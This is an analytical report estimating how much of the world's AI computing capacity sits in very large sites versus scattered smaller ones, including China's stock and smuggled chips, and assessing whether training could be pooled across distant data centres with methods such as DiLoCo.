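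Microsoft's Fairwater sites have grown in large phases. The Atlanta campus had roughly doubled its initial 370,000 H100e by December 2026, and Wisconsin's first phase of about 450,000 is due to be followed by a second of similar size in 2027. If the chips are Blackwells, a single phase has 150,000 to 180,000 GPUs, about twice as many as the five-building network Ardestani and colleagues describe. Fairwater could therefore support training runs several times larger than Grok 4's, even if no network extended beyond one phase. But Epoch AI lists both OpenAI and Microsoft as users of each site, so one developer may not have a whole phase to itself.

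Google's campus in New Albany, Ohio, grew more gradually. Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that it had 54,000 H100e in September 2024, 110,000 in June 2025 and 210,000 that October. Google introduced new TPUs over the same period, so the buildings probably contain different generations. The 100,000 H100e added in October 2025 would be more than 400 pods if they were TPU v6e chips, or about five if they were Ironwoods. Either way, a training run across the campus would depend on the scale-out network between pods.

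### The discount from site to cluster

The table compares each site's capacity with the largest network and the largest run on record there. A question mark means the figure is unknown.

| Facility | Capacity (H100e) | Largest documented network (H100e) | Largest documented run (H100e) | Run as a share of the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Ethernet cluster, 2024 | 24,576 | 24,576 | 16,000 | 65% |
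| Meta's five emptied buildings | 129,000 | 129,000 | 98,000 (short test, location inferred) | 76% |
| Colossus 1 | 200,000 in early 2025, 280,000 now | At least 100,000 | 100,000 | 50% in early 2025 |
| Prometheus | 770,000 | 208,000 (probable) | ? | ? |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | ? | ? | ? |
| New Carlisle | 818,000 | ? | ? | ? |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | ? | ? | ? |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (September) | 450,000 | ? | ? | ? |
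| Google New Albany (June estimate) | 210,000 | ? | ? | ? |

Some runs may have been larger. Salpekar and colleagues mention models that other developers trained on 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs. 200,000 GPUs would be almost all of Colossus 1.

One training run can probably use half to three-quarters of a site built for training. This reduces the usable chips at every site and excludes sites where the usable part is smaller than the minimum cluster size of 100,000 H100e. If a run can use half of each site, a site needs at least 200,000 H100e to qualify. Sites that large held 28% of the running stock in September 2026, so the clusters would hold 14%. If a run can use three-quarters, a site needs 133,000 H100e. Sites that large held between 28% and 40% of the stock, so the clusters would hold 21% to 30%.

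The 40% of the stock in sites of at least 100,000 H100e therefore falls to between 14% and 30%. The lower part of that range seems more likely to me for the tracked sites as a group, because many are general cloud campuses, while the documented runs come from facilities built for training.

The share would be higher if it included every chip on a shared network, whether or not one run has used it, because Meta networked all the GPUs in its H100 clusters.

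Developers often choose much smaller runs than their sites would allow. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 6,144 GB300s, or about 15,000 H100e, for 22 days. Its later reinforcement learning, in which the model practised tasks and learned from the results, used about 10,500 GPUs. For every GPU that updated the model, four or five others generated attempts at the tasks. Generating attempts is inference, so only about 2,000 GPUs had to exchange updates in every step.

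The discount may be larger at the largest sites, because failures become more frequent as runs grow. At the per-GPU failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a run on all of Colossus 2's roughly 590,000 GPUs would be interrupted every eight or nine minutes. A full restart takes about ten minutes at 100,000 GPUs, so ordinary synchronous training would hardly progress. A run on half the site would be interrupted every 17 minutes. This is close to the case in which Salpekar and colleagues calculate 44% effective training time with ordinary restarts and 80% with their method.

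## The chips outside large sites

About 60% of the AI chips running in September 2026, measured by computing capacity, were outside the known sites of at least 100,000 H100e. Smaller sites in Epoch AI's database hold only 1.4 million H100e, or 4% of the running stock. The other 56%, about 18 million H100e, is in places that the database doesn't list, some of which could be large campuses.

If "scattered" means in a site below 100,000 H100e, between 4% and 60% of chips are scattered. What we know about the owners of the unlisted chips suggests the share is between a quarter and a half.

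Sites below that threshold can still be large. The 22 smaller sites in the database averaged about 64,000 H100e in September, four times the number of H100s that Meta used to train Llama 3.

### Ordinary cloud regions

Most of the unlisted chips probably belong to the "hyperscalers" (Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle), which own around 60% of the computing capacity of Nvidia's chips and nearly all TPUs and Trainiums. Cloud companies sell computing by region, usually a group of data centres around one city. They put GPUs in many regions so that customers can rent them close to their own data, but they don't publish how many each region has.

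Owners differ a lot in how much they concentrate their chips. xAI had nearly all its chips at its two Memphis sites. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e of Nvidia chips in the first three quarters of 2025, and about half of that went to Abilene. Microsoft seems to concentrate its chips the least of the three. It had perhaps 3.9 million H100e of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025, judging by Epoch AI's comparison with xAI, while its Atlanta campus, the largest AI site in the world that October, had 370,000. The remaining nine-tenths could be in ten sites of similar size or in a few hundred small ones.

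A large site made up of Amazon's standard buildings could easily go uncounted, because Epoch AI finds these buildings hard to analyse from above. One building with 30,000 Trainium2s has about 20,000 H100e, which is a small deployment on its own, but five side by side have about 100,000 H100e.

### Specialist clouds

CoreWeave, the largest of the companies that mainly rent out AI chips, reported 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts (MW) of capacity across 32 data centres at the end of 2024. The average data centre therefore had about 7,800 GPUs and 11 MW. Nearly all the GPUs were H100s or H200s, so this average is equivalent to about 7,800 H100e.

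The average has probably risen since. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave was running 497,000 GPUs, or 781,000 H100e, a year later. Even if the company had opened no new data centres in 2025, the average would have been only 24,000 H100e. Some of its sites are much larger. State of AI Report's *Compute Index*, an inventory of publicly reported clusters, lists one CoreWeave cluster with 42,000 H200s. Several of the company's data centres may also share a campus, in which case they would count as one site here.

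Smaller rivals run clusters of roughly the same order of magnitude. Lambda has 10,000 GB300s in one cluster (25,000 H100e), and Nscale has over 12,600 at Sines in Portugal (about 32,000 H100e). Below them are many smaller operators. viabandwidth's *State of GPU Cloud* (2026), based on a commercial directory, counts 588 operators offering GPUs in July 2026, with capacity in 48 countries. Network evidence confirmed only 157 of them as direct operators, so many of the rest may be reselling someone else's chips.

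Most of these companies fall under "Other" in Epoch AI's ownership data. That category has roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing capacity, or about a sixth of the world's. The figure is what remains after subtracting the big buyers' chips, and it is uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips properly, and the correction removed about a million H100e from "Other".

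### Company server rooms and national projects

Nvidia's revenue split gives an upper limit on what ordinary companies could have bought. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, the five hyperscalers accounted for slightly over 50% of its data-centre revenue. "Sovereign AI", Nvidia's term for projects that governments outside the US promote, made up 15% in 2025. That leaves about a third for everyone else. This third also includes specialist clouds and AI developers such as xAI, so the share for companies' own server rooms, which Nvidia doesn't report separately, is probably a good deal smaller.

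Most publicly known corporate systems are small. State of AI Report lists 4,032 GB300s at the trading firm Jane Street, 2,176 Blackwells at the drug maker Roche and 1,016 B300s at its competitor Eli Lilly. Together these total about 18,000 H100e, less than 0.1% of the running stock. Roche's chips are spread across the United States and Europe. Tesla is an exception, with 120,000 H100e of training capacity in September 2025 by its own count. Epoch AI gives control and data privacy as typical reasons for companies to buy their own chips.

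Sovereign projects mostly belong to companies, so they overlap with the specialist clouds. A typical operating project has 4,000 to 10,000 Blackwells, or 10,000 to 25,000 H100e. Deutsche Telekom's in Munich has up to 10,000, Firebird's in Armenia has 6,144 and Naver's in South Korea has 4,000. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appeared to have less computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle campus. Europe's chips are therefore either in fairly small sites or in unreported ones.

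### Universities and national supercomputers

Publicly owned supercomputers are the best-documented small deployments, and they hardly affect the total. State of AI Report lists 13 running systems with Nvidia's Hopper chips at national centres and universities, with about 63,000 GPUs in total. Germany's JUPITER has 23,536 and Switzerland's Alps has 10,752, while nine of the other 11 have between 1,400 and 6,200 each. The 13 systems combined have less than a third as many GPUs as Colossus 1, and about 0.2% of the running stock.

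That leaves out older machines and those with AMD or Intel chips, so a second estimate is useful. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems and found that the public sector owned about 15% of their total performance in early 2025. The dataset totaled about 1.1 million H100e, so public systems had about 170,000, or 2.5% of the stock then running. Leading public systems have grown 1.9-fold a year. If all public systems grew at that rate, they would have had about 1.4% of the running stock by September 2026.

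A single order could change this. Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois plans a system with 100,000 Blackwells (about 250,000 H100e), four times the capacity of all 13 Hopper systems combined.

### What cluster inventories leave out

Lists of known clusters cover a small part of the stock. Pilz and colleagues estimated that their list covered 10% to 20% of global AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. Epoch AI still gives that estimate for its GPU clusters database, which grew out of their list.

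Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted 460,904 deployed Hopper GPUs as of 1 July 2026. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China by October 2025, so the index covers about 12% of them.

Most of the GPUs missing from the inventory belong to large companies that don't publish their clusters, so the 12% figure doesn't mean that the other 88% are scattered. The table compares the October 2026 version of the inventory with estimates of what each owner has bought. The purchase estimates for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle come from the research firm Omdia and cover only 2024.

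| Owner | Hopper GPUs bought | Hopper GPUs in the inventory | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (Colossus 1) | 200,000 | 200,000 | 100% |
| CoreWeave | 241,000 by the end of 2024 | 42,000 | 17% |
| Meta | 350,000 planned by the end of 2024 | 49,152 | 14% |
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 14,400 | 3% |
| Amazon | 196,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Google | 169,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Oracle | 125,000 | 0 | 0% |

Meta's entry doesn't include its cluster of 129,000 H100s. The State of AI Report's rule is that where a source doesn't disclose a GPU count, "none is invented". That is sensible for an inventory, but it means we can't infer from a missing entry how the chips are arranged.

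Whether a system appears in the inventory depends on publicity. In July 2026 the inventory listed about 100,000 GB200s and GB300s running worldwide. By October it listed 550,000 at Colossus 2 alone, based on a post by Elon Musk. Pilz and colleagues had a similar problem. Their dataset included about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs and about half of Meta's capacity, but none of Apple's. They also excluded any system that had less than 1% of the leading system's performance when it opened. In March 2025 that threshold was about 2,000 H100e, so a smaller system opening then would have been excluded even if its owner had publicised it.

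Pilz and colleagues considered the overall distribution broadly representative despite the gaps. Their country shares have held up fairly well. They put 75% of performance in the United States and 15% in China, and Epoch AI later estimated 72% and about 10% from trade data. But the distribution can't be representative of site sizes. Colossus 1 has 43% of the Hoppers in the July inventory but about 5% of those Nvidia shipped, so scaling the inventory up to the world would exaggerate that site's share almost ninefold.

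### China

China's chips are the hardest to account for because official figures lack detail, companies are secretive and many of the chips were imported illegally. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up there, including Chinese-made chips. That share of the stock running in early December 2026 would be about 3.7 million H100e.

Official figures imply that China has less than 10% of the world's running stock. Trivium China (2026) reported in May that Inner Mongolia had 277 exaflops of AI computing power, roughly 17% of the national total. That puts the national total at about 1,630 exaflops, about twice the 788 that *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) gives for June 2025. Tao's figure is for 16-bit operations, of which an H100 performs about 990 trillion a second. If Trivium's figure is also for 16-bit operations, China had about 1.65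 million H100e in May, when 10% of the world's running stock was about 2.3 million. Smuggled chips may explain some of the difference, since their owners have little reason to declare them.

#### The largest known sites

Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that it has 81,000 H100e (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000), or about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity in November. Colossus 2 has grown since, and the share is between 5% and 6% on Epoch AI's December figure. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* expects a fourth AI building to open in late December, which would bring the campus to 104,000 H100e.

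The campus also shows how counting buildings can mislead. It has three zones of nearly identical three-storey data centres, but those in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so they probably contain ordinary servers. The three AI buildings now running hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. By August, about 11% of all the 910Cs available for use were at Horinger, a large share for one campus.

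Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs broadly and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. One is Huawei's campus in Wuhu. The other has 123,000 H100e, possibly for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*.

If Wuhu has about 100,000 H100e, the three Chinese sites have about 300,000, or 8% of China's estimated stock. The three largest American sites have 3.3 million, or 12% of the American stock. China's stock therefore looks only somewhat more dispersed relative to its size, and undiscovered sites could close the gap. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds for that reason. The Chinese sites are still much smaller in absolute terms, and a single site would need 40% of China's stock to hold 4% of the world's running stock.

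#### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are the part of China's stock most likely to be in small lots. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

Diverted chips seem to leave the legal supply chain in bulk and reach buyers in small batches. Two alleged schemes, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100e in Epoch AI's table of diversion cases. Inside China, reporters found 70 to 100 sellers. One said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found that server listings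 had an average stock of about 1,200 GPUs, and listings for separate cards about 400.

Small purchases don't prove that the chips go to small data centres, because one buyer can place many orders. But the plans reported so far are also for modest sites. Quartz reported that Chinese firms intended to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in the western deserts, an average of about 3,200 per site.

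#### Small state-backed centres

Chinese local governments have backed many AI computing centres. Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, counts 60 "intelligent computing" centres in 2023, in addition to 14 national supercomputing centres. In early 2025 the press reported that many of the newer centres stood largely idle. Some were badly located, and others were set up for training jobs that did not materialise.

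Demand has changed since then. In September, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad because it couldn't make enough for Chinese customers. That makes a general glut of usable AI chips unlikely. But many older cards could still be idle while new Ascends are scarce, and no recent count shows how many of the small centres are busy. According to Trivium China, the central government has repeatedly told local officials not to overbuild low-quality data centres.

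New Chinese projects are larger. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at one site in Inner Mongolia. Those chips would equal about 78,000 H100e, nearly as much as Horinger has now, and would make up only part of the site's eventual capacity.

Chinese companies also rent chips in data centres abroad, equivalent to about a million H100s in 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Because those chips are outside China, they aren't part of its stock.

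### Why inference is spread out

Latency is the usual explanation for keeping chips outside large sites. It matters for software that has to respond in a fraction of a second, such as voice assistants or the systems that choose what appears in a social media feed, and Google and Meta use a lot of computing power for such recommendations. It also matters for agents that make many short requests in a row. A round trip between London and Virginia takes about 60 milliseconds through fibre, which adds six seconds over a hundred requests. Latency hardly matters for a chatbot that takes seconds to write an answer.

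Legal and political reasons are harder to engineer around. Some governments require certain records, such as health or financial data, to stay in the country, so a bank or hospital under such a rule needs chips there even if foreign ones are cheaper. Many governments also want computing power at home. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* tracks 185 sovereign AI projects, 59% of them for infrastructure. The motives it lists include local investment, models that reflect local languages, and less dependence on the United States or China. The infrastructure projects can put chips somewhere other than the cheapest large site.

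Electricity may be the most important reason chips sit outside large sites. Running 100,000 H100e takes roughly 90 MW of IT power with Nvidia's B300s, or about 145 MW with H100s, and few existing data centres have that much to spare. One with 20 MW free can take about 9,000 B300s (23,000 H100e) and start earning money from them long before a new campus gets its grid connection. Cooling is a further limit in old buildings, because modern AI servers draw more than ten times as much power per unit of space as the industry average. An operator who can cool only a few such racks in each hall will have to spread them across many halls.

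Inference can also run in very large sites. DeepSeek wants its 160,000 chips for answering users and has no current plans to train on them, and Anthropic rented Colossus 1 at least partly to serve users. A chip's use is therefore poor evidence of its location, and even if most chips were serving users, a large share of them could still be in very large sites.

### A range for the scattered share

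The table groups the chips that were running in September 2026 by what we know about their location. The third column is our judgement of how much of each group is in sites below 100,000 H100e.

| Group | Share of the running stock | Part of the group in small sites | Contribution to the scattered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed sites of at least 100,000 H100e | 40% | None | 0% |
| Listed smaller sites | 4% | All | 4% |
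| Unlisted chips in China | About 8% | 70% to 100% | 6% to 8% |
| Unlisted chips of smaller clouds, sovereign projects, companies and public bodies | About 13% | 60% to 100% | 8% to 13% |
| Other unlisted chips, mostly hyperscalers' | About 35% | 20% to 70% | 7% to 25% |
| Total | 100% | | 25% to 50% |

The Chinese share is high because Cottier and Bye's search found so few sites near 100,000 H100e. The 13% figure for smaller owners is Epoch AI's "Other" category, a sixth of the world's stock, minus an allowance for smuggled chips and for sites already in the database. Most of this group's known clusters are far below the threshold, but some of these owners rent space on large campuses.

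Most of the uncertainty comes from the hyperscalers. The best evidence on their chips is Epoch AI's further three months of searching, which raised the listed share by 11 percentage points, 10 of them in sites of at least 100,000 H100e. If the chips still unlisted were distributed the same way, only about 10% of the world's stock would be outside large sites. But researchers tend to find the big sites first, so the sites they find next should be smaller on average. The range of 20% to 70% allows for both possibilities.

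An error in the estimated size of the world's stock would change the figures throughout the table. Epoch AI's interval for the share of the stock it lists runs from 30% to 79%. At most 29% of the stock could be outside large sites if 79% is listed, and up to 73% if only 30% is.

The share in very small deployments, of a few hundred or a few thousand chips, must be lower than 25% to 50%, but the data don't show by how much. The documented examples, mainly public supercomputers and corporate server rooms, make up no more than 1% or 2% of the stock. CoreWeave's average of 7,800 GPUs per data centre in 2024 suggests that sites of that size were once normal even for a large specialist. Most of today's stock is newer, and a building that held 7,800 H100s in 2024 could run about 5,000 B300s on the same power, equivalent to almost 13,000 H100e.

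## Training across sites without moving chips

Distance alone is only a small obstacle to training one model across two sites. If each site holds a complete copy of the model, the sites only have to exchange updates. Even for a trillion-parameter model, two wavelengths of light in one optical fibre could carry those updates over 1,000 km. Mixed chip types, failures and software are bigger obstacles. But the published long-distance experiments used models far smaller than today's largest, so the case for pooling distant sites at frontier scale still depends partly on calculation.

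### The bandwidth between two sites

In ordinary data-parallel training, neither site starts the next step until it has the other's update. As with two halls on one campus, only one combined update has to cross in each direction, or 2 TB for a trillion parameters at two bytes each. The bandwidth needed each way is

bandwidth = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ (seconds per step × steps between exchanges)

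If a step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange updates after every step, they need 1.6 terabits per second (Tb/s) of bandwidth between them. Two GB300 GPUs can send that much through their network cards, and a large site has tens of thousands of GPUs. Exchanging updates only every hundred steps reduces the requirement to 16 gigabits per second (Gb/s).

Long-distance fibre can handle either rate. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated 1,000 km of standard fibre and found that one wavelength could carry 52 billion 16-bit values per second, or about 830 Gb/s. Two wavelengths would be enough for an exchange at every step, and a fibre can carry dozens.

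The calculation leaves out several things that would raise the bandwidth requirement. It spreads the transfer evenly over each step, but the chips produce their updates only in the later part. If the link were busy for only half of each step, it would need 3.2 Tb/s. Shorter steps also need proportionally more bandwidth. With many sites in a ring, each site has to send almost twice the size of the update, because the partial sums go round first, then the finished result.

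Latency is a small problem for data parallelism. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through fibre, which hardly matters when it happens once per ten-second step. Tensor parallelism requires 400 exchanges for each portion of data, which would add two seconds of waiting over that distance, so developers have to keep it inside a site.

Pipeline parallelism can run across sites and sometimes needs less bandwidth than data parallelism. Suppose the model represents each token (a short piece of text) with 16,000 two-byte numbers at the point where it is split between sites, and a step covers 10 million tokens. Then 320 GB crosses in each direction per step, which requires about 260 Gb/s.

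*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) compared data parallelism and pipeline parallelism between buildings, using Meta's hardware and simulations. Data parallelism worked better for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For mixture-of-experts models, pipeline parallelism became the better choice as the number of experts grew, because each added expert enlarges the update that data parallelism has to send between buildings. But each site in a pipeline holds only part of the model, so neither can continue training without the other.

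### Exchanging updates less often

Google DeepMind researchers introduced DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. All sites start from the same parameters.
2. Each site trains alone on its own data for a set number of steps.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones and sends the difference.
4. The differences are averaged, and a second optimiser uses the average to update the shared parameters.
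5. The sites receive the new parameters and start the next round.

In symbols, with M sites, shared parameters θ and site m's parameters θₘ after its local steps:

Δ = average over the M sites of (θ − θₘ)

new θ = outer optimiser(θ, Δ)

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The average difference is 0.08, so simple averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also has momentum, so it moves the parameter further if earlier rounds pushed it in the same direction. Momentum gives much better models than simple averaging.

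The idea comes from federated learning, in which phones and other devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central computer. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes the main drawback. The models at different sites diverge while they train separately, so combining their results works less well than combining updates at every step.

Later versions of DiLoCo reduce the traffic between sites and the time they spend waiting for each other. Streaming DiLoCo divides the parameters into fragments and sends them at different times, using 4 bits per value. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) also removes the need for every site to finish together. Its central synchroniser runs on ordinary processors and can proceed with an update from a single site. It waits briefly for others if there is time,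 and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. A site that fails can copy the current parameters from another site and rejoin.

In their experiments, each site sent one of 24 fragments of the model at every step. Doing the same for the trillion-parameter model with ten-second steps would take 67 Gb/s at 16 bits per value, or 17 Gb/s at 4 bits. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the sites' parameters differ slightly after each exchange, which makes training more robust to communication failures.

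Compression can fail in ways that a short test doesn't reveal. In a very small model that Reddy trained, 4-bit updates raised the final loss (the model's prediction error) by 1.8% after 40 rounds and by 86% after 640. This happened because the central copy applied exact updates while the sites applied rounded ones, so the copies drifted apart. The increase disappeared when the central copy used the rounded updates too.

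### Results so far

Douillard, Rush and colleagues divided the chips into eight independent groups and compared the resulting models with ordinary training. The differences in average benchmark scores were small:

| Model | Training data | Text benchmarks, DiLoCo v ordinary | Image benchmarks, DiLoCo v ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 5 billion parameters | 1 trillion tokens | 69.8% v 70.1% | 58.8% v 58.7% |
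| Mixture of experts, 2.8 billion active parameters | 170 billion tokens | 67.9% v 68.4% | 55.1% v 54.9% |

They also found comparable performance for a dense model with 9 billion parameters.

Google has also tested the method over real distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gb/s. At two bytes per parameter, sending a full update for that model would take 38 to 96 seconds. Training with Decoupled DiLoCo finished more than 20 times as fast as it would have with conventional synchronisation.

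Larger models exist outside Google. 0G, the company behind the DiLoCoX training framework, says the framework scaled to 107 billion parameters in 2025. It also describes Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model from March 2026 that anyone with suitable hardware could help train. Both examples demonstrate model size, but they are weaker evidence on quality than Google's side-by-side comparisons.

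These training runs are all far from frontier scale. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the 5-billion-parameter model needed about 3 × 10²² operations. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is about 17,000 times as high. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that their method performed better relative to ordinary training as models grew, but they saw this trend in models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, and it might not hold up to a trillion.

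### What companies have done

Google trained its first Gemini model across multiple data centres, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, but it is unclear how many sites it used or how far apart they were. The sites could have been neighbouring buildings or separate campuses.

The locations of Google's large campuses would suit multi-campus training. SemiAnalysis identifies two groups of them, one in Ohio and one in Iowa and Nebraska. In Epoch AI's June 2026 data, the Iowa and Nebraska campuses (Council Bluffs, Omaha, Papillion and Lincoln) together had about 510,000 H100e, and the Ohio campuses (New Albany, Columbus and Lancaster) had about 520,000. Each group had around two-thirds of the capacity of the largest single site at the time. The campuses in each group are within roughly 100 km of one another, but the data don't show whether Google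 uses them for the same training run.

Microsoft says a dedicated fibre network links its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 1,100 km apart, so they can work on one training job. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told Transformer that the company had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres. Together, the campuses have about 1.2 million H100e, roughly 60% more than Atlanta alone. Microsoft is evidently serious about long-distance training, but we don't know how much of either campus a single run has used.

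In June 2026, Epoch AI judged that clusters spanning several campuses were uncommon and that developers had demonstrated them only below frontier scale. Later evidence suggests growing interest but doesn't clearly overturn that judgement. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of GPUs working as one machine, but in linked buildings at a single location. In November, Shilov (2026) reported in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that Google, Cisco and Marvell were targeting networks that join clusters across regions.

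Li, Golden and colleagues say that Meta needs to spread future training jobs over regions that may be more than 200 km apart, and they tested its methods with up to 500 km of fibre on spools. They considered only methods that leave the result of training unchanged, because approximations such as DiLoCo would complicate model developers' work. That may be why DiLoCo remains rare at the frontier. A company that can still buy more fibre or build a larger campus has little reason to risk making its best model slightly worse.

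### A few large sites on private fibre

Pooling would be easiest among a few large sites with one owner. Each of these sites would have enough memory to hold the whole model. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, which covers the parameters, gradients and optimiser state. A trillion-parameter model needs 16 TB, the memory of 200 H100s, plus more for intermediate results. A site of 100,000 H100e has room for hundreds of copies.

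An owner can handle different generations of chips if each site uses only one. The sites exchange only parameters, so their internal networks and numbers of chips can differ. In ordinary synchronous training, the owner would still have to balance the load between fast and slow sites, as with the mixed chips at Colossus 1.

DiLoCo can tolerate a speed difference without such careful balancing. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a small model on a mix of TPU v6e and v5p chips, with the slowest groups 18% behind the fastest, and then added another 10% of variation. When every group had to wait for the others, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. The flexible synchroniser raised this to 100%, with about the same scores. It still waits briefly for slower groups, and without that wait average image scores fell from 37% to 26%.

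Those chips were all Google's. Combining a TPU site with an Nvidia site would also require two versions of the training software that run the same model in nearly the same way, including how they round numbers. That seems feasible because the sites would exchange ordinary arrays of numbers, but small differences could build up over months. Software already exists for distant sites that use one make of chip; Nvidia added support for training across data centres to its NeMo framework in early 2025.

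Chip failures become a stronger argument for loose coupling as training runs grow. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated clusters in which each chip failed about once a year. In their comparison, the ordinary method could drop failed chips and continue within tens of seconds, much faster than a full restart.

| Simulated chips | Useful training time, ordinary method | Useful training time, eight decoupled groups |
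|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 88% | 98% |
| 1.2 million | 58% | 88% |

Real chips seem more reliable than the simulated ones. Lee, Bayani and colleagues report one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours when Meta trained its Muse Wonder model, or one every 5.4 years for each GPU. At that rate, about 800,000 GPUs would together fail as often as the 150,000 simulated chips. So decoupling would bring only a modest gain for a run the size of today's largest sites, if the ordinary method recovers from failures as quickly as the simulation assumes.

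The fibre can also fail. In Reddy's small experiment, missing 2% of the exchanges made no measurable difference, while missing 10% raised the loss by about 2.4%. A synchronous run would have to stop during an outage or continue with only one site.

### Dozens of medium sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concludes that a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites, joined by 4,800 km of fibre, is technically feasible. A signal would take about 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, which is short compared with a training step.

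The sites in that plan would be new data centres near gas power plants with spare capacity, averaging 435 megawatts each, far more than a typical medium site today. Existing sites may lack suitable fibre between them, and laying it could take longer than setting up the software. Low-communication training reduces this problem, because even the 17 Gb/s in the earlier example would use only a small part of the capacity of one wavelength on a fibre.

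Adding many sites also makes the training itself less efficient. In synchronous training, more sites mean either a larger batch or less work per site. Beyond a certain batch size, more data per step hardly speeds up learning. With DiLoCo, more sites train separately between exchanges, so more copies of the model can drift apart. Google's published tests went up to 16 groups, enough to cover one cloud company's larger campuses but not a run across 50 or 100 sites.

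Medium sites that serve users could still help at quiet times. Douillard, Rush and colleagues used DiLoCo to train a 2-billion-parameter model on four groups of chips, adding twelve more groups at intervals to simulate borrowing chips at night. The run finished in 62% of the time it took without the extra chips, with no clear loss of quality. Ordinary training with the same borrowed chips took 80% of its original time, because it had to pause to reorganise and send larger updates. When the borrowed chips only doubled the number of groups, DiLoCo finished in 75% of its original time and ordinary training was no faster.

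This matters for pooling because an owner could train a larger model without shutting down its services. But the borrowed chips would contribute for only part of each day, and a site would need enough free memory to hold the model whenever it joined the training.

### Thousands of small sites

Bandwidth is a serious limit on ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, sending one 2 TB update would take three days, and sending the 144 GB update for a 72-billion-parameter model would take more than five hours. Covenant-72B's method compresses updates 146-fold. If that ratio is measured against two-byte values, the 144 GB update would take a little over two minutes to send.

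Small data centres would do much better than homes. At 10 Gb/s, a trillion-parameter update at 4 bits per value takes less than seven minutes to send, so a site could exchange one about every 40 training steps if each step takes ten seconds. Too little memory would rule out more of these sites than slow connections would. A room with 64 H100s has about 5 TB of GPU memory, less than a third of the minimum for training a trillion-parameter model. Several rooms could each hold part of the model and work as a pipeline, but they would then have to exchange data for every batch, and one room's failure could stop the rest.

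Smaller sites are also slower, even when the model fits on their chips. If a site with 200 H100s needs many minutes for a step that a large campus finishes in seconds, the training software can give the site's update a small weight, but then the site contributes little to the training. Operators would also have to support many kinds of chip and handle sites that join and leave during training.

Trust is another difficulty when the sites have different owners. A participant could send a false update, so the organiser needs a way to check the work or deter cheating. DiLoCoX relies on protected hardware for this, while Covenant's network relies on financial incentives, according to 0G. Anyone who controls a site with a full copy of the model could also steal it, unless the hardware keeps the parameters secret.

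Epoch AI expects engineers to overcome the problems of mixed devices and trust. It finds that decentralised training over the internet is growing about 20-fold a year and is technically feasible at frontier scale, but thinks developers using this method are unlikely to gather frontier-scale computing power this decade. A cutoff could give small operators more reason to cooperate, but it would also make their chips more valuable for other work.

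### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning suits scattered chips much better because most of the work can be inference. In Beam's training, four or five GPUs generated attempts for every one that updated the model. Around 80% of the chips could therefore be outside the training cluster, in separate groups that generate attempts without waiting for each other.

These chips also need to hold less in memory than a training site does. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter fits on 13 H100s, while training it takes at least 200. Sending that copy to a small site takes about 13 minutes at 10 Gb/s, and the site can keep using the previous version until the new one arrives. Sending back a batch of 100,000 attempts, each 10,000 tokens long, takes only six or seven seconds, because the batch is about 8 GB at eight bytes per token.

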